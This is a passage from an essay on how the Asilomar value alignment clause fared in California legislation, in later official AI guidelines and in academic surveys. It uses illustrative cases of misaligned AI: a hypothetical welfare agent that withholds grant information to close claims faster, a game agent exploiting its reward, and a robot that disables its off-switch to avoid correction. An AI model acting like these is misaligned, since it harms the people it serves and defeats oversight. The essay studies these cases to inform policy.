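In spring 2018, before the endorsement, the committee held a joint hearing on AI with the Assembly's select committee on emerging technologies to help members and staff understand the subject, according to the committee's 2019 analysis. In the passages the analysis quotes, the hearing's background paper said that legislators tended to associate future AI with driverless cars and lost jobs. It also warned that software some courts used to predict reoffending might reinforce bias. Walsh had this kind of system in mind when he told FLI that value alignment was already a problem, but the paper discussed it as a matter of bias and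 safeguards. Members therefore already had a way to discuss such cases without relying on the clause.

Later committee documents give no sign that the clause drew attention either. In 2023 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the clause without comment and described the list of principles as covering research ethics, transparency and accountability. The "key admonition" that the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff picked out of ACR 215 in 2025 was about catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee's *2017-2018 Legislative Summary* (2019) lists a resolution on Global Accessibility Awareness Day in its contents, but not ACR 215.

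## Did any later bill or resolution build on the endorsement?

California's legislators came closest to building on their endorsement of the value alignment clause with a 2019 bill that would have written all 23 Asilomar principles into the state's Government Code, but it did not become law. Other Californian documents since 2018 have cited the principles, or ACR 215, the resolution that endorsed them, mostly to support shared prosperity or to warn about catastrophic risk, and have hardly used the clause.

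### "Already state policy"

The first citation came less than three months after the endorsement, in the Little Hoover Commission's *Artificial Intelligence: A Roadmap for California* (2018). The commission is an independent state agency that advises the governor and the Legislature on improving state government, and four of its members are legislators. It had been studying AI while the Legislature was considering ACR 215.

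A box in the report reprints six of the principles as "a sampling". They concern dialogue with policymakers, transparency in court decisions, personal privacy, shared prosperity, the importance of advanced AI, and superintelligence. The value alignment clause is missing, but that means little on its own, since a random choice of six from the 23 principles would leave out any given one about 74% of the time. A dislike of speculative subjects can't explain the omission, because the commission included superintelligence even though it thought general AI was probably several decades away or more.

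The commission applied only one of the principles. It recommended a plan to prepare workers for AI, with apprenticeships and on-the-job training, and said these programs should be an early priority in state government. Its reason was that sharing the benefits of AI broadly, "as embodied in the Asilomar AI Principles", was "already state policy".

That is a generous reading of a resolution that didn't need the governor's approval and required nobody to do anything. But it shows how an endorsement can matter without legal force, because people who want a policy can argue that the state has already agreed to it. The same argument would work for value alignment, which the Legislature endorsed in the same sentence as shared prosperity.

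The commission could have raised value alignment when its report noted that California's parole authorities were using COMPAS, the software Toby Walsh had given as an example of a badly aligned system. The report also describes Stuart Russell's research centre, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, as working to make AI beneficial to humans, but doesn't mention alignment there. The commission wanted the state to protect the values of autonomy, responsibility, privacy, transparency and accountability. Its phrase "our human values like privacy" referred to things that AI might threaten, whereas the clause treats human values as the standard for a machine's goals.

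### AB 594 and the Government Code

Assembly member Rudy Salas introduced Assembly Bill 594 (AB 594) in February 2019 as a one-sentence placeholder, saying only that the Legislature intended to pass a law on AI. In March he replaced it with a full bill, the California Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020. Under this version (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 594*, 2019), the state would appoint a chief AI officer and create an eight-member advisory commission, including an AI professional from industry, a professor and a labor representative. The Little Hoover Commission had recommended AI officers and an AI commission four months earlier, so Salas seems to have combined its proposals with the Asilomar list that Kevin Kiley had brought to the Legislature in 2018.

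The bill includes the value alignment clause word for word, but only in its definitions section, which defines the term "23 Asilomar AI Principles" by printing all 23. The bill then uses the term once, in directing the new commission to develop a policy framework, with advice and strategies to "establish an ethical framework informed by the 23 Asilomar AI Principles".

A definition imposes no duty, so developers could have ignored the clause without breaking the law. The commissioners' duty would have been light enough that they could have discussed the clause, decided that nobody could assure alignment, and left it out of their framework, which the list would still have "informed". Their report, due by 1 January 2022, was to be "advisory only", and the state would not have had to follow it. The clause would have become binding only if the commission had selected it and both houses and the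 governor had then approved a second statute.

Even so, AB 594 went further than ACR 215. It would have given the principles to people who had to write a report by a deadline, and who might have had to decide what "human values" or "highly autonomous" meant in practice. Of the four degrees of uptake, it would have counted as a citation in a statute, with some chance of leading to an equivalent item in an official list.

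Few legislators may have known this was at stake. The official digest at the top of the bill describes the AI officer and the commission in detail but does not mention the Asilomar principles. Neither does the short summary of AB 594 in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 459 (Kiley)* (2019), a staff analysis of another AI bill. Anyone who relied on these summaries would have thought AB 594 was about jobs and state technology.

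AB 594 was still waiting for a hearing in that committee in April 2019. Its March version would have added a definition of AI to the Government Code. Five years later, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of a bill on the most powerful AI models, noted that state law had no definition of AI, so AB 594 can't have become law in that form.

### What Kiley and FLI asked for next

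Kiley's next bill, AB 459, left the clause out. He told the privacy committee that the bill "builds on ACR 215" by making sure that state agencies used AI in a "fair, secure, ethical, and beneficial manner". It depended on AB 976, a bill by the committee's chair, Ed Chau, to create a commission on AI in state government services. AB 459 would give the commission the task of recommending, by 1 November 2020, minimum standards for state agencies' use of AI.

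The standards had to cover four subjects:

- accountability, including human responsibility for AI tools, appeals, records of their use, and explanations
- safety and security, including reliability and protection against misuse
- the privacy of California residents
- monitoring of AI's impact, including lost jobs, bias, accuracy and "unforeseen consequences"

FLI had asked for almost the same thing when it wrote to the committee in support of AB 976. It suggested that the new commission develop minimum standards on accountability, safety and security, privacy, and impacts such as job losses and discrimination. The staff wrote of AB 459, "That is precisely what this bill does." They also thought the bill took account of the Little Hoover report, so it is unclear whether Kiley got the four subjects from FLI.

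FLI's letter had a chance to suggest what California's standards should cover, and FLI chose topics other than value alignment. This omission is better evidence than most, because FLI knew the subject well, while a legislator who leaves it out may never have heard of it.

FLI may still have been interested in the clause. The standards were for tools that state agencies used, and in 2018 these were simple. The Little Hoover Commission had surveyed 84 agencies that July, and of the 25 that replied, 80% said they were not using AI. The report's examples of what agencies did automate were processing templates for notices, putting due dates in a calendar, and running a chatbot. None of these is "highly autonomous", so a demand to assure their goals would have seemed odd. FLI probably asked for standards that suited these tools. If so, it was treating alignment as a matter for more advanced systems,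 the attitude Walsh had complained about in 2017.

AB 459 might still have caught the problem with the welfare agent from the earlier example, which sped up claims by no longer telling families about a school clothes grant. An office required to monitor its tools for unforeseen consequences could have noticed that applications for the grant had collapsed, if someone had counted them. The other standards would have helped less. The bill called for an appeals process, and the committee corrected its wording to cover decisions "made by" AI tools rather than decisions "to use" them. But the agent never decided against the families who missed the grant, so they had nothing to appeal. Monitoring also finds such a fault only after people have lost money, while the clause calls for designers to prevent it.

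AB 976 had passed the privacy committee by 2 April 2019 and was waiting in a second Assembly committee, where AB 459 was due to follow. AB 459 would take effect only if AB 976 became law by the start of 2020. A commission could have met every requirement in AB 459 without considering alignment, so the bills' progress matters little for the value alignment clause.

### Two resolutions on the same day

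On 14 August 2023, the Assembly approved two resolutions on AI principles. ACR 96, by Assembly member Josh Hoover, repeated the Asilomar endorsement with newer signature counts. Senate Concurrent Resolution 17 (SCR 17), by Senator Bill Dodd, was about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House paper from October 2022.

| | ACR 96 | SCR 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | The 23 Asilomar principles | The Blueprint's five principles |
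| What the Legislature would do | Express support for them as guiding values | Commit to "examining and implementing" them in its legislation and policies |
| Assembly | 74–0 | Unanimous |
| Senate | No vote | 33–0 |
| Outcome | Failed | Adopted |

Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) lists the votes on ACR 96, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) gives its outcome. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SCR 17 (Dodd)* (2023) gives the Senate vote on SCR 17, and Local News Matters (2023) reported the Assembly vote and the resolution's adoption.

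SCR 17 is stronger than ACR 215 and ACR 96 because it commits legislators to implementing the Blueprint. A court could not enforce any of these resolutions, but a legislator could remind colleagues of the commitment in SCR 17. The Blueprint describes itself as a guide to automated systems that are "aligned with democratic values", but its five principles (on safety, discrimination, privacy, explanation and human alternatives) do not include the alignment of a system's goals.

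Nobody registered opposition to ACR 96, and its failure does not show that legislators had turned against the Asilomar principles. The privacy committee approved it 10–0 and sent it to the consent calendar, the list for uncontroversial measures. On 23 August the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee, where it stayed until the two-year session ended in 2024. The most likely reason is that senators saw no need to endorse a list that the Legislature had already endorsed. ACR 215 remained in place, so the failure of ACR 96 changed very little.

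ACR 96 failed, and Hoover's argument for it did not mention value alignment, although the clause has a principle to itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96 (Hoover)* (2023), he said the resolution included "ethical principles such as safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability". Safety, privacy and accountability are easy to find among the 23 Asilomar principles, but fairness is not, unless one counts a research question in Principle 2 about how to make legal systems fairer. Hoover also hoped that people would use AI in a way that "aligns with the highest ethical standards", but this is about users' conduct, while the value alignment clause is about a system's own goals.

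The committee's staff also misdescribed the principles. They wrote that the principles aim to put people's well-being ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profit. They then wrote that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" that AI researchers and executives had raised in an open letter that May, although Principle 21, which the staff had reprinted in full, names "catastrophic or existential risks". Hoover and the staff seem to have described what they expected a list of AI principles to contain in 2023, which was safety, fairness, privacy and accountability.

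SCR 17 took no account of the earlier endorsement, partly because of how Dodd's office produced it. In January 2023 the office gave ChatGPT the White House's summary of the Blueprint and asked it to draft a resolution. Neither the prompt nor the summary would have led the chatbot to ACR 215. The committee's staff did not make the connection either, although ACR 96 was already before the committee when it considered SCR 17 on 27 June. The staff analysis of each resolution omits the other.

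The analysis of SCR 17 ends with an experiment in which newer chatbots drafted the resolution again. Google's Bard got the Blueprint's principles wrong, listing them as human-centred design, transparency, accountability, fairness and safety. Value alignment was not on its list. Bard was trained to predict likely text, so its answer gives a rough idea of what official lists usually contained by then, although one mistaken answer from one chatbot is hardly evidence.

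### Citations since 2024

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee have cited ACR 215 in analyses of several AI bills. The first of these was SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which would have required the developers of very large AI models to take precautions against "critical harms". The 2024 analysis introduces the Asilomar principles as one of several frameworks for responsible AI and then summarizes most of them "in broad strokes", leaving out the last two, on self-improving systems and superintelligence. (ACR 96 was still waiting in the same committee.)

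In this summary the value alignment clause becomes "align human values with innovation". Read literally, that reverses the clause, because it makes human values conform to innovation instead of making AI systems conform to human values. The staff surely did not mean this. It is probably a slip in a long sentence that compresses thirteen principles, but it is easier to make if one takes alignment to mean a general harmony between technology and society. The summary also omits everything that makes the clause a design standard, including its references to goals, high autonomy and assurance.

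SB 1047 itself was about what a model could do. It required developers to determine whether a model had a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to create a weapon of mass destruction or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The list also included doing the same amount of damage through autonomous actions that would be crimes if a human did them, which was closer to the value alignment clause.

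However, the bill assessed a model's capabilities rather than its goals. A model with excellent goals could still be hazardous under the bill, which also counted capabilities that would appear only after outside experts modified the model. A model with terrible goals would have raised no concern if it was too weak to do much harm. Both judgements would have been reversed under the clause, so it was not an obvious precedent for Wiener's bill. The staff found a better precedent near the end of the list of principles and emphasized it, that people should recognize AI's risks as "potentially catastrophic or existential". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill later that year.

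The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) and, two months later, its *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) both quote the advice to "recognize that [AI's] risks are potentially catastrophic or existential" as a "key admonition from these principles". This advice appears in none of the Asilomar principles, but the wording matches the staff's own 2024 summary, with "its" changed to "[AI's]".

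The source, Principle 21, is more demanding. It requires people to plan for AI's risks and reduce them, especially the catastrophic or existential ones, with effort in proportion to each risk's "expected impact". Expected impact normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people deserves as much effort as an accident that is certain to kill a thousand. Under the staff's version, people need only recognize the risks, so someone could comply by agreeing that AI might be catastrophic and then doing nothing.

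Other signs also suggest that the 2025 passages are standard text. Both say that ACR 215 "added the State of California to that list". In 2024 this meant a list of the principles' endorsers, including Stephen Hawking and DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, but by 2025 the staff had cut the sentence about them, so "that list" no longer refers to anything. All these analyses carry the same staff initials. The strongest sign is that the same passage introduces one bill that proposed to add a legal defence and another that proposed to remove one. SB 813 would protect developers against claims for personal injury and property damage if a private body had certified their AI. AB 316 would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had caused the harm autonomously. The passage therefore probably did not influence the content of either bill.

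AB 316 would have been a natural place to cite the clause, since the bill concerns harm done by systems that act on their own. Principle 9, on the responsibility of designers and builders, would have fitted even better. The staff cited neither in their two analyses. The closest they came to value alignment was a quotation from the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, which expresses the hope that responsible practices will help to align decisions about AI "with intended aim and values". That passage is about people's decisions about a system, not the system's own behavior.

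The passage does not appear in every committee analysis of an AI bill. A week after the AB 316 hearing, the committee took up a bill to register independent AI auditors and set minimum standards for their work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) warns that AI models might evade their developers' control and argues that outside audits could establish whether a system works as its makers claim. It does not cite ACR 215, although such audits could help provide the assurance that the clause calls for.

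## Do later lists of trustworthy AI properties contain the clause?

Five well-known official lists of trustworthy AI properties appeared between 2019 and 2023, and none has an item that requires a system's goals and behaviour to align with human values. They come from the European Union's expert group, the OECD, UNESCO, the White House and NIST, the American standards agency whose framework California's committee staff quoted in 2025. All five include related ideas, such as human oversight and respect for rights, but a system with the wrong goal can satisfy any of these. The lists often give more practical guidance than the clause does.

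### The five lists in 2026

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. These cover human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fairness (including diversity and non-discrimination), the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. The guidelines are voluntary, and the Commission still had them on its website in July 2026.

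The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, and the 2024 text is still current. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to implement it.

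UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021 and appears not to have revised it since. The list has four values (human rights and dignity, flourishing ecosystems, diversity, and peaceful and just societies) and ten principles. The principles include safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, along with less common subjects such as public awareness and literacy.

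The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights has the weakest standing of the five. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) announced it in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as a guide for protecting the public's rights, but it did not constitute US government policy, as the legal news site JD Supra pointed out. The announcement is now in an archive of the Biden White House, labelled as historical material "frozen in time". The Blueprint's principles are safe and effective systems; protection against algorithmic discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; and human alternatives, consideration and fallback. In 2023, the California Legislature committed itself to implementing them.

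NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. Much of the document describes what organisations should do to achieve these, under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In August 2026, NIST's web page for the framework carried a notice that a revision was in progress, so the list may soon change.

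### Which elements of the clause appear?

The clause has six elements: which systems it covers, who must act, what must align, what it must align with, how sure the alignment must be, and how long it must last. All five lists are broader than the clause in which systems they cover and who must act. UNESCO's covers all AI systems. The Blueprint is broader still. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it applies to any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes or aid decisions. All five lists would cover the sentencing software COMPAS, which the clause probably does not cover.

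The lists also address more people than the clause, which covers only design. NIST has guidance for organisations that design, buy, deploy or use AI, and the OECD's principles apply to anyone who plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle.

The table therefore compares the lists on the other four elements.

| List | Nearest item | Shares with the clause | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Trustworthy AI respects ethical principles and values | Values, behaviour, duration | Goals, assurance |
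| OECD | People and organisations respect human-centred values throughout a system's life cycle | Values, duration | The system's own goals and behaviour, assurance |
| UNESCO | Respect for human rights, freedoms and dignity | Some human values, behaviour, duration | Goals, assurance |
| Blueprint | Safe and effective systems, with testing before use and monitoring afterwards | Behaviour, some assurance, duration | Goals, human values |
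| NIST | Valid and reliable systems, with objective evidence that they suit their intended use | Behaviour, assurance, duration | Goals, human values |

None of the lists in the table mentions goals. The other parts of the clause appear separately. The EU group, the OECD and UNESCO use values as a standard but don't demand proof in the same item, while the two American lists include requests for evidence about something other than human values.

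### Objectives appear in the definitions

NIST and the OECD both use the concept of a goal in their definitions of an AI system. NIST defines it as one that produces outputs such as predictions and decisions "for a given set of objectives". In the OECD's current definition, a system infers its outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD explains that it changed the definition in 2023 partly to recognise both kinds. An implicit objective is one that nobody wrote down, such as one that a system acquired in training. With the same change, the OECD also recognised that some systems continue to evolve after deployment.

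These points are close to the reasons for the clause. A machine may pursue something its designers never specified, and what it pursues may change while people are using it. But the OECD mentions objectives only to define AI systems, and none of its five principles sets a condition on those objectives.

Many AI systems can be thought of as choosing, from a set *C* of permitted actions, the one that maximizes an objective *f*. The clause is partly a condition on *f*, since it requires what the system pursues to match what people value. The items on the five lists mostly restrict *C*, check how well the system performs, or let somebody intervene when the result looks bad. All of these can work as intended even when *f* doesn't match what people value.

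### Respect for rights and human-centred values

Respect for rights restricts *C*. The welfare agent in the earlier example stopped telling families about a school clothes grant because claims then closed faster. Suppose it had 50 possible letters, and rules on privacy, discrimination and accuracy excluded 20. The agent would still choose whichever of the other 30 closed claims fastest, and that letter doesn't mention the grant. A further rule could require the letter to mention it, but somebody would have to think of that rule, and anyone who did could have put the grant into the objective instead.

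Enough restrictions make a bad objective harmless. An agent that can only send one of three approved letters can't do much damage, whatever it is trying to maximise. But the clause covers highly autonomous systems, which can usually take many more actions, so the people writing the restrictions have much more to anticipate.

The OECD's second principle has wording close to the clause's "human values". Under it, AI actors (the OECD's term for the people and organisations active in a system's life cycle) should respect "democratic and human-centred values" throughout that life cycle. The principle is more specific than the clause about which values it means, giving as examples non-discrimination, equality, freedom, dignity, individual autonomy, privacy, diversity, fairness, social justice and labour rights. Much of this list resembles Asilomar's Principle 11.

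However, these values govern what AI actors do. The officials in charge of the welfare agent could sincerely hold all of them, treat claimants equally, protect their data and offer them appeals, and still make the mistake they made, which was to choose a target that left something out. The King Midas problem is a gap between what a person values and what he asks for, and requiring him to have good values does not close it.

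The OECD's first principle is closer to being about aims, because under it people should pursue "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet", including less inequality. By that standard the loss of the grant is a bad result, and an office that took the principle seriously would want to fix it. But this is again an aim for people, who can want beneficial outcomes while the agent aims at fewer days per claim.

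The EU guidelines apply a standard of values to AI itself by calling for trustworthy AI to be ethical, "respecting ethical principles and values". Of all the phrases in the five lists, this is the closest to an equivalent of the clause. If respecting values includes having the right goals, the main difference is that the clause also demands assurance. But "respecting" values more naturally means not violating them, which is also what Principle 11 requires. The phrase is also not one of the seven requirements that translate the group's general aims into practice, and none of those requirements is about a system's goals.

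UNESCO's (2021) nearest phrase is in its preamble, where it hopes that ethical research will "anchor AI technologies in human rights", as well as in values and principles. Giving a technology suitable goals would be one way to do this, but UNESCO's four values and ten principles don't require it. California's "consonance with human values" was also in a recital.

### Human oversight

All five lists provide for human oversight. The EU group and UNESCO each make it a separate item, and the OECD includes it among the safeguards for human rights and values. The Blueprint gives people a human alternative to an automated system. NIST puts the ability to shut down or modify a system under safety.

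Oversight is most useful when nobody can be sure that a system's goals are right. An organisation can therefore meet the oversight requirement with a system whose goals are wrong, as long as a competent person can watch it and step in. Whether that person steps in depends on what they can notice.

If one payment in every 100 is wrong, an overseer who checks 300 randomly chosen files has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad payment (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and a better chance if she checks more. Random checks are good at finding departures from the rules, but she could read 3,000 of the agent's letters and mark them all correct, because no rule says they must mention the grant.

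In May 2024 the OECD added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". This was the revision's main response to such systems. Other changes dealt with disinformation, misuse, responsible business conduct and environmental sustainability.

The people revising the text were thinking about capable systems. The report behind the revision, OECD (2024), includes a chart of governments' views on the top risks of advanced AI. When the OECD announced the new text, its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, said it addressed general-purpose and generative AI. But the new provision is about what people can do once a system poses a risk or has misbehaved, while the clause is about designing the system to have suitable goals from the start. The OECD also doesn't specify who must find the behaviour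 undesired, so ministers who are glad to pay fewer grants would see no reason to override the welfare agent.

A strict override requirement rules out some bad goals in systems capable of resisting correction. In the off-switch analysis by Stuart Russell's group, a robot that is certain of its objective disables its switch. Such a robot would fail the OECD's test because nobody could override it. To this extent, the OECD's text overlaps with the clause. But a system with the wrong goal can still pass the test if it accepts correction or is too weak to resist it.

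### Robustness and validity

A robust system keeps performing well when conditions change, which is valuable if its objective is good. The CoastRunners agent would become more robust if it learned to drive in circles on every course. NIST adds that a robust system should minimise harm to people in unexpected settings, which would exclude some dangerous behaviour but not a harmless, pointless goal.

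NIST's first characteristic, "valid and reliable", comes closer to the clause. NIST defines validation as confirming, through "objective evidence", that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. It also wants systems to operate correctly over their entire lifetime and recommends continued testing or monitoring after deployment. These points cover much of what the clause means by "assured" and "throughout their operation".

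The standards differ because an intended use depends on what the people who build or use a system want it to do, which need not match human values. One of the steps under Manage is to determine whether a system "achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives". This test is stronger for including both, because purposes and objectives can diverge. Midas's touch, for example, achieved his stated objective but defeated his purpose. An assessor who checked both would have found the fault, and might also ask whether closing claims faster was helping families.

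But if ministers wanted the agent to cut spending on grants, and it did, it would achieve both its purpose and its objective. In Iason Gabriel's terms, NIST's test can cover intentions as well as instructions, but the clause requires alignment with values.

The framework might still have saved the grant. Under Map, the office should document the agent's possible effects on individuals and communities, and consult people outside the development team. A caseworker or a parent could have mentioned the grant then. Under Measure, the office should monitor the agent's behaviour and give users a way to report problems. The clause has no comparable advice on finding what an objective leaves out, so an office would probably learn more from NIST's framework.

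An office that knew about the lost grants could also follow the framework and keep the agent as it was, documenting the losses as a remaining risk. NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, and it lists accepting a risk as a possible response. It does want development and deployment to stop when a system poses unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already occurring or a danger of catastrophe, but officials are unlikely to put a missed clothing grant in that category.

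NIST also allows for properties that nobody can measure, and says organisations should document that they can't be measured. This would probably suit Yoshua Bengio, who thought the word "assured" in the clause was too strong. Under the clause, a developer who couldn't determine what a system's goals were would not meet the standard, even if they documented this carefully.

### What does NIST mean by "align"?

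The sentence that California's committee staff quoted is in NIST's executive summary. In it, NIST expresses the hope that responsible practices can help "align the decisions" people make when they design, build and use AI with "intended aim and values". Because the sentence contains both "align" and "values", a quick reader could easily mistake it for a version of the clause.

NIST, though, wants to align decisions made by people, such as a manager's decision to buy a system, an engineer's choice of training data, or an official's choice of where to use it. The sentence is about whether such choices fit what the organisation was trying to do. The Govern function is similarly meant to connect the technical side of AI design to "organizational values and principles". An organisation's values may be much narrower than human values, and "can help" is much weaker than "can be assured".

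NIST uses the word in this everyday sense elsewhere. It plans to align its guidance with international standards, suggests aligning tests with the conditions in which people will use a system, and notes that two organisations' ways of measuring risk may not align. In AI research, by contrast, alignment refers to the goals the machine itself pursues.

Someone could argue that the distinction matters little, because designing a system includes choosing its objective. NIST itself writes that designers create an AI system's "concept and objectives". If the chosen objective fits good values, perhaps the system will too.

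It may, and good decisions improve the odds, but a system can still fail to share its designers' values even when their decisions reflected those values. The designers may choose an objective for excellent reasons and leave out something they care about, as Midas did. Or they may choose a good objective, but training produces a system that pursues something else.

An appendix to NIST's framework contains a closer match to the clause. It describes the jobs that people do around AI, and includes "incorporating context-specific norms and values in system design" in the work of human factors specialists. Francesca Rossi said the clause required values to be built into a system's design in this way for each job and task. But the line doesn't mention goals or require anyone to show that the work succeeded, and because it is part of a job description, an organisation could not use it to test whether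 a system was trustworthy.

### How complete is the absence?

The OECD tells readers to consider its principles as a whole, which suggests that the elements of the clause might be spread across them. The text covers human-centred values, undesired behaviour, beneficial outcomes and requirements that apply throughout a system's life, and its definition of AI mentions objectives. A conscientious developer who read the whole text would probably try to give a system good goals.

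But the pieces are not connected as they are in the clause. The values apply to what people do, the requirement about undesired behaviour is that people can intervene, and the objectives appear only in a definition. An auditor could find evidence that a developer meets each of the five principles without asking what the system's goals are, a question the clause would require.

None of the five lists contains a clear equivalent of the clause, although a generous reading of the EU group's phrase about ethical values might find one. Official bodies wanted AI to respect human values and wanted evidence that systems worked properly, but they left out a requirement to show that a system's own goals were the right ones. This omission does not amount to a total lack of influence or interest.

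This conclusion does not extend to China. The most important possible counterexamples are the Beijing AI Principles and China's national governance principles, both from 2019. If either text required AI to conform to human values, it would have the standard that NIST and the Blueprint lack. To be equivalent to the clause, the requirement would also have to apply to the goals AI systems pursue. A requirement that applied only to research and development would be about people's decisions, like NIST's sentence.

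## How did researchers who compared AI guidelines classify the clause?

Four comparisons of AI guidelines, published between 2018 and 2020, included the Asilomar principles, but none had a category for value alignment. One used "human value" as a keyword under a broad heading, another mentioned alignment as one way of doing good, and the other two had no closely matching category.

Researchers who review AI guidelines collect documents that set out principles for AI, assign each principle to a category (called coding), and count the documents in each category. Coding matters most for the clause because it can reasonably fit several categories. A coder who notices the words "human values" might file it under doing good. One who thinks of King Midas, whose wish was granted too literally, might file it under preventing harm, and one who thinks of a robot that disables its off-switch might choose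 human control. Only a scheme with a category for the goals of AI systems would keep the clause separate.

The four reviews are *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020).

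| Review | Documents | Categories | Where alignment with human values appears | How common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues | 6 | 5 | In none of the five | No count |
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | 10 | "Human value" is one of 11 keywords for Humanity | No separate count |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 11 | Under beneficence, as a way to promote good | 41 documents for beneficence, with 2 cited for alignment |
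| Hagendorff | 22 | 22 | In none of the 22; the nearest is human oversight, control and auditing | 12 documents for oversight |

### AI4People: from 47 principles to five

AI4People was a European initiative whose committee, chaired by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, wrote recommendations for policymakers. The committee combined six existing lists of principles because it did not want to produce yet another. These were the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration, IEEE's general principles, a statement by a European Commission ethics group, a code proposed by a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups. Together they contained 47 principles, which the committee condensed into five.

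Four of the five principles come from bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. The committee added explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

Floridi and colleagues draw on Asilomar for all five principles. They cite its principle on the common good for beneficence; its warnings about an arms race, self-improving systems and the upper limits of AI for non-maleficence; human control for autonomy; shared benefit and prosperity for justice; and transparency for explicability. They never cite the value alignment clause, yet they conclude that the five principles "capture the meaning of each of the 47 principles". Francesca Rossi, one of the thirteen authors, knew the clause well and had called it the principle closest to her heart.

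The committee came close to drawing the distinction on which the clause depends, between what developers do and what the technology does. Under non-maleficence, the members noted that the six documents leave it unclear whether developers or the technology itself should avoid doing harm, or "whether it is Frankenstein or his monster" that people should guard against. Under justice, they noticed that AI technologies should benefit people according to Asilomar, while the *development* of AI should promote justice according to the Montreal Declaration. The clause concerns the technology, since it sets a standard for the goals a machine pursues. But the committee decided that the point was simply to prevent harm, whether it came from people's intentions or from a machine's unpredicted behaviour. When both sources of harm are put in one category, a requirement about a machine's goals looks like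 one more warning against harm.

That is a reasonable simplification for people advising governments, but it casts doubt on the claim to have captured all 47 principles. In the case of the welfare agent that stopped telling families about a school clothes grant, people could condemn the loss as a breach of non-maleficence once they noticed it. Explicability would help staff find out why the agent had changed its letter. Neither principle would require anyone to establish in advance that the agent had the right goal.

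Starting from bioethics may have made this loss more likely. A drug has no goals, so bioethics never needed a principle for checking a treatment's goals. Even experts often can't see how AI works, and the committee added explicability to address this difference from medicine. It could also have added a sixth principle for systems that pursue objectives.

Other Asilomar wording did survive. The committee used "capability caution", the heading of Principle 19, in its own heading for non-maleficence, and *Seen but overlooked*, a later paper on animals in AI ethics, repeats the phrase in its summary of AI4People. However, the paper explains the phrase as assuming that there are no limits to AI, whereas Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about AI's upper limits. The summary includes nothing of Principle 10.

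### Keywords for "Humanity"

Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used software for part of the coding. They chose keywords for ten topics and used word vectors to find similar words. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the words that tend to appear nearby (in this case, in news articles), so words with similar uses get vectors pointing in similar directions. The researchers measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each keyword, they ranked other words by this score and kept every word above the first one with an obviously different meaning. They counted a document as covering a topic if any of the resulting words appeared in it.

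The keywords for the topic Humanity include "human value", "beneficial", "dignity", "freedom", "common good" and "education". The clause therefore counts towards Humanity, but the topic is broad enough that a promise to fund computer education in schools would count too.

The Asilomar list would have covered the topic "Humanity" even without the value alignment clause, because other principles mention dignity, freedoms and the common good. It would also have kept the keyword "human value", since Principle 11 is headed "Human Values". Removing the clause would only have lowered the count of how often the term appears. Topic coverage therefore can't be used to work out how many documents contain a similar clause.

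Searching for the word "align" would have had the opposite fault, because it would have counted passages that set no requirement for a system's goals. Zeng and colleagues warn that one word can have several meanings. "Race", for example, refers to competition in the Asilomar principles but to a possible source of bias in a list by UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions. "Align" is ambiguous too. NIST uses it in its everyday sense, and Floridi and colleagues recommend public participation to ensure "alignment with societal values" when governments assess which tasks to keep away from AI.

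### Alignment as a way of doing good

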